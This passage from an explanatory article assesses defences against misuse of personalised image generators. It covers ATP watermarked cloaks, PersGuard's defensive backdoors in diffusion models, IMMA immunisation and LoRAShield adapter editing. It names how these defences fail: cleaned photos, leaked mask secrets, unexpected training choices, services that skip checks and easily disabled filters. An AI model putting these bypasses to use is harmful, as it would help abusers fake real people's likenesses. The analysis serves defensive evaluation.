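T turns the photo x into coefficients and T⁻¹ turns them back into pixels. M is 1 where the mark goes and 0 where the cloak goes.

Each coefficient depends on every pixel in its block, so even a small edit disturbs the mark. When Li and colleagues resized photos, 97% of the coefficients changed, compared with 78% of the pixel values. They also had to adjust how the program computes the cloak, because the usual method limits the change to each pixel, and this alters the coefficients that hold the mark. Applying the limit to the coefficients instead cut the share of wrongly read bits from 8% to 0.05%.

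### Untouched, cleaned and never protected

Suppose a woman protects her photos with ATP, and a stranger submits four of them to a service that checks for the mark. If the photos are unaltered, the service reads the marks correctly and trains the model, but the cloak spoils the result, as it would without the mark.

If the stranger cleans the photos first, that may remove the cloak, but it also removes the mark. The service refuses a photo if more than 3 of the mark's 32 bits are wrong, and it refuses the whole request if at least one photo in four fails this check.

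Photos that never had a mark are harder to deal with, and ATP has no separate rule for them. If the service's software reads random bits from such a photo, about 16 of the 32 will be wrong. The chance of three or fewer errors is about one in 800,000, so the service would refuse nearly every ordinary photo, including an honest user's new selfies. Exempting unmarked photos would not solve this, because a thoroughly cleaned photo looks the same. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, cleaning left 50% of the bits wrong, the same as chance.

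A service could instead require a mark on every photo and issue the marks itself. Honest users would need a mark without a cloak, since the cloak would ruin their portraits. Li and colleagues' figures suggest this is feasible. With the mark alone, 11% of generated pictures had no detectable face, about the same as the 10% for unaltered photos, and the face match fell only from 0.71 to 0.64. But the service would have to confirm that the person asking for an uncloaked mark was the person in the photo, and that identity check would then provide most of the protection.

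### What the 100% success rate measures

Li and colleagues chose 50 people from each of two face collections, used eight photos of each person, and protected four of the eight. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DreamBooth and generated 16 pictures of each person. They counted protection as successful if a picture's quality fell below a set level or the service refused the request.

Compression, resizing and generative cleaning weakened all four plain cloaks, but with ATP the success rate was 100% for every cloak. This means the service detected the cleaning every time, though the cloaks themselves may not have survived. The tests did not measure how many honest requests a service would refuse.

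The cloak now has only half the coefficients, but it still has to work on photos that nobody has cleaned. The table shows the share of generated pictures in which a detector found no face.

| Cloak | CelebA-HQ: cloak alone | CelebA-HQ: with ATP | VGGFace2: cloak alone | VGGFace2: with ATP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 46% | 52% | 68% | 82% |
| AdvDM | 66% | 67% | 61% | 86% |
| CAAT | 47% | 63% | 78% | 79% |
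| MetaCloak | 49% | 70% | 50% | 63% |

ATP did not weaken any of the cloaks on this measure, but the comparison is inexact because Li and colleagues set new limits on the size of ATP's changes. These changes are hard to see at normal size but noticeable when the image is enlarged.

ATP depends on keeping its mask and block size secret. An abuser who knew only one of them still failed the check, but when the abuser knew both, the protection success rate fell to 33%. Li and colleagues consider such a leak extremely unlikely because there are far too many possible masks to guess. But the secrets could also leak from a service that holds them, and any other service reading the same marks would need them too, so the risk would grow with the number of services taking part.

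Reading the marks on four photos adds only a few hundredths of a second to the almost six minutes it takes to train the model.

### If one service does not check

Suppose five services train models from customers' photos and 100 people want to copy someone whose photos carry ATP. All 100 clean the photos first, and each tries only two services, chosen at random. If all five services check for the mark, nobody gets a model. If one does not, each person has a two in five chance of choosing it, so about 40 people succeed. If everyone tries all five, or if somebody posts the name of the service that does not check online, all 100 succeed.

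The mark gives no protection at the fifth service, which doesn't check for it, and the cleaning has already removed the cloak. Descript's consent check depended on its competitors in the same way. The fifth service may also gain customers from the strict ones, including honest people whose unmarked photos those services refused.

Li and colleagues accept a similar limit, since ATP is no better than an ordinary cloak against people who train at home. They aim only to stop services from unknowingly helping abusers. Home training also needs a capable computer and some skill, so a check could still stop people who depend on a paid service.

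### PersGuard: a hidden response in the base model

PersGuard, which Liu and colleagues introduced in February 2025, changes the base model, so nobody has to alter any photos. A person or a government agency asks the model's maker to protect someone's face. Before release, the maker plants a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular input triggers. If somebody later personalizes the model to depict the protected person, one version of PersGuard adds a warning symbol to the picture, another leaves only the background, and a third replaces the person, for example with Superman.

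The difficulty is that the abuser's training changes the model's weights and could erase the backdoor. PersGuard's training therefore has three objectives. Let f be the original model, which stays fixed, and g the copy that the maker will release. The replacement version uses these losses:

- Behaviour: ‖g(xₜ, t, c₁) − f(xₜ, t, c₂)‖². The caption c₁ contains a rare word, as in "a [rare word] person", and c₂ names the replacement. Lowering this loss makes the released model respond to the rare word as the original would respond to "Superman".
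- Preservation: ‖g(xₜ, t, c₃) − f(xₜ, t, c₃)‖². This works like DreamBooth's prior-preservation loss, with an ordinary caption such as "a person" as c₃.
- Retention: ‖g(x′ₜ, t, c₄) − ε‖². Here x′ is a photo of the protected person, c₄ is the caption an abuser would probably train with, and ε is the noise that really went into the photo.

The maker minimises behaviour + 0.5 × preservation + 0.1 × retention.

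The retention loss is the same error that the abuser's DreamBooth training is meant to reduce. Because the maker has already reduced it, training on the protected person's photos changes the weights very little and the backdoor survives. Photos of somebody else start with a larger error, so training on them changes the weights more and overwrites the backdoor. In a test without the retention loss, later training removed most of the backdoor's effect. SafeSpeech's voice cloak similarly makes a recording too easy for the model to learn from.

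Retention requires the model's maker to train on photos of the person who asked for protection and then publish the resulting weights. The experiments do not test whether anyone could recover the person's appearance from those weights.

### How well PersGuard works

Liu and colleagues planted PersGuard backdoors for five faces in one copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1, then personalized it on each person. The generated pictures scored between 0.51 and 0.55 for similarity to the person's photos, compared with 0.75 to 0.91 without protection, and at least 0.95 for similarity to pictures of Superman. These scores measure general resemblance between pictures and do not come from a face-recognition system, but the high Superman scores leave little doubt that the backdoors replaced the person with Superman.

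When Liu and colleagues mixed in clean photos from outside sources, PersGuard still kept similarity to the protected subject low, whereas four face cloaks lost much of their effect.

The results depend heavily on how well the maker predicts the abuser's choices. The next table gives similarity to the protected subject, so lower scores are better for the defender. An unprotected model scored about 0.84 in a comparable test. The broader version of PersGuard trains on ten rare words, several general class names and five captions.

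| What the defender knows | Anti-DreamBooth | SimAC | PersGuard | Broader PersGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The abuser's photos, rare word and caption | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| The photos only | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Only other photos of the subject | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.56 |

When the abuser used photos of the subject that the defender had never seen, the basic version gave no protection but the broader version did. This is the broader version's clearest advantage over cloaks. Liu and colleagues say it beat the cloaks under all three conditions, although SimAC scored better on this measure when the defender knew the photos but not the wording.

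PersGuard worked about as well against LoRA as against DreamBooth. It was much weaker against Textual Inversion, where similarity fell only from 0.79 to 0.66, because that method doesn't change the model's weights.

The most important limit of these tests is that the later training lasted only 50 steps, while DreamBooth usually takes about a thousand. PersGuard depends on the weights changing very little, so the experiments do not show that it would survive ordinary personalization.

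A backdoor for one person could also affect others, because they all belong to the class "person". The warning-symbol version lowered similarity from 0.74 to 0.54 for unprotected subjects of the same class. The replacement version avoided this. Protection weakened slightly as the number of protected subjects in one class grew.

### IMMA: a bad starting point for training

PersGuard makes the protected photos easy for the model to learn from, so that training changes little. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, take the opposite approach, called model immunization, and look for weights from which training on a chosen subject goes badly. If w stands for the base model's weights, v for the parts that personalization trains, and L for the error on the subject, the maker chooses w to

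maximise L(w, v*), where v* = the v that minimises L(w, v)

This is the same kind of nested problem as Anti-DreamBooth's, but the defender adjusts the model's weights instead of the pixels. IMMA approximates the abuser's training with a single step, adjusts the weights to make the result worse, and repeats.

Zheng and Yeh tested IMMA on models from which researchers had erased one kind of object, such as parachutes or churches. A classifier recognised the object in 1.3% of the pictures from these models. After brief LoRA training the figure rose to 45.5%, but with IMMA it reached only 2.2%. IMMA also reduced the classifier's accuracy on pictures of the other nine kinds of object from 70.6% to 49.3%, which is more damage than most companies would accept to protect one subject.

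IMMA's personalization tests used photos of ten individual things, including a car and a purse, but no faces. On one of two measures, IMMA reduced resemblance by an average of 28% with the LoRA form of DreamBooth and 12% with ordinary DreamBooth. With ordinary DreamBooth, the protected model learned a chair and a lighthouse better than the unprotected one did.

*GIFT* (2025) tries to reduce the damage to other subjects, and reports better resistance than IMMA while keeping the model useful. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from ATP's) later tested IMMA and three other immunization methods, and its results cast doubt on the whole approach. When the abuser trained as the maker had expected, IMMA reduced resemblance to five artists' styles by 18% to 24%. A single unexpected training choice cut the reduction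 to between 1% and 5%. For another method, which protects several styles at once, the average reduction fell from 21% to −5%, meaning the immunized model learned the styles better than the original did. Preparing IMMA for the unexpected choices did not restore its protection.

Those tests covered artists' styles, not faces, and did not include PersGuard. But PersGuard's own results also worsened when the maker guessed wrongly. The maker has to guess before releasing the model, and an abuser can keep trying after that.

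### LoRAShield: editing an adapter before sharing it

Some people want to share a model of themselves. An actor might publish an adapter for fan art but object to its use for sexual or violent pictures. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose in *LoRAShield* that the hosting site edit such an adapter, at the owner's request, before anyone can download it.

LoRAShield replaces BA, the correction that an adapter adds to the weights W, with an edited version, D. Let u be the embedding of an unwanted word, such as "nude", and s the embedding of a word with the opposite meaning or of an empty caption. The program chooses D to minimise

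‖u(W + D) − s(W + BA)‖² + λ‖D − BA‖²

The first term makes the adapter treat the unwanted word like the safe one. The second keeps the edited adapter close to the original, so it still produces the person or style. To cover paraphrases, a language model supplies synonyms, and the program also trains D to withstand small changes to the weights. It then splits D into two small matrices, so the file keeps the same form. The site does not need the owner's photos, and the edit takes about 14 seconds.

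Chen and colleagues used an automatic nudity detector to test two adapters for art styles on three base models.

| Base model | 3D style: before | 3D style: after | Pixel art: before | Pixel art: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| DreamShaper | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Realistic Vision | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.09 |

The protection still worked when they merged the edited 3D-style adapter with each of five others, and no score exceeded 0.08. Hostile prompts produced more nudity with the original adapter than with the edited one.

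There is less evidence for likenesses. The main measurements included only one adapter of a real person, Donald Trump, and Chen and colleagues removed bloody imagery from it, not nudity. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score for how closely the pictures matched the unwanted idea fell from 14.1 to 12.7, a small change on a measure they admit is insensitive to local details. They also edited a celebrity adapter from Civitai, which then blocked a sexual prompt that had worked before, but this was a single case.

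The LoRAShield paper does not test further training on an edited adapter, which it expects would damage the adapter's ordinary uses. It concedes that a determined abuser could train a new adapter on pictures generated by the edited one. LoRAShield also does not protect a person when somebody else posts an adapter of them without asking, unless the site edits every adapter of a person. It would suit a site that let people share their own likeness after a consent check, as Civitai has said it might.

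### Base models that are already public

PersGuard and IMMA need the maker to act before release. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0, the model that brought image generation to home users, in August 2022. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), its licence was effectively unenforceable once anyone could download the weights, and users could easily switch off its filter for sexual images. People modified the model and uploaded their own versions, which others modified again. Stability AI cannot add a backdoor to any of these copies.

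Liu and colleagues planted their backdoors in copies of four Stable Diffusion versions, from 1.5 to 3.5, but the unprotected originals are still in circulation. They acknowledge that PersGuard fails if the abuser has a model without the backdoor, but argue that this is less common because most people use whatever official model is available. That argument is weak for the older versions, because their official models have no backdoor.

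The timing also leaves out most future victims. Suppose a maker releases a protected model in January, and in June a student learns that a classmate is making fake pictures of her. The maker can protect her in its next model, but the classmate already has the January one, so she would have had to ask for protection before she had any reason to.

Protecting new models could still help, because older models may become less attractive as newer ones improve, and because a few makers supply much of what people use. Kamachee and colleagues found that one family of open video models, Wan 2.x from Alibaba, accounted for 94% of the sexual videos they counted by model on Civitai. A safeguard in that family would have reached far more users than one in a little-used rival. But the old models are still good enough to copy a face, and even one capable new model without protection would give abusers an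 alternative.

ATP does not have this timing problem, because a service can start checking photos at any time, whichever base model it uses. But photos already online have no marks.

No company is publicly known to have adopted ATP, PersGuard, IMMA or LoRAShield. The nearest equivalent is from Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image models, and it targets kinds of pictures instead of particular people. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes filtering sexual material out of the training data and then training the models further to suppress what remained. Cinder, a testing company, used almost 4,000 prompts to try to obtain sexual images of identifiable people or of children. The extra training reduced the weaknesses Cinder found by 77% to 98%, and the finished models had less than a tenth as many as other popular open models.

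This evaluation did not cover adapters or other further training. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to make such changes harder but has not measured this. It says that it cannot fully withdraw a model after release. It also relies on licences that require users to run filters. A licence may work against a business that the company can identify and pursue, but it is much less useful against an anonymous person at home, as Stable Diffusion showed.

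Unlike PersGuard, suppressing sexual images protects people who have never asked for protection and requires no photos of them. But it does not stop somebody from making a damaging fake in which the person is clothed, such as a picture of a teacher being arrested.
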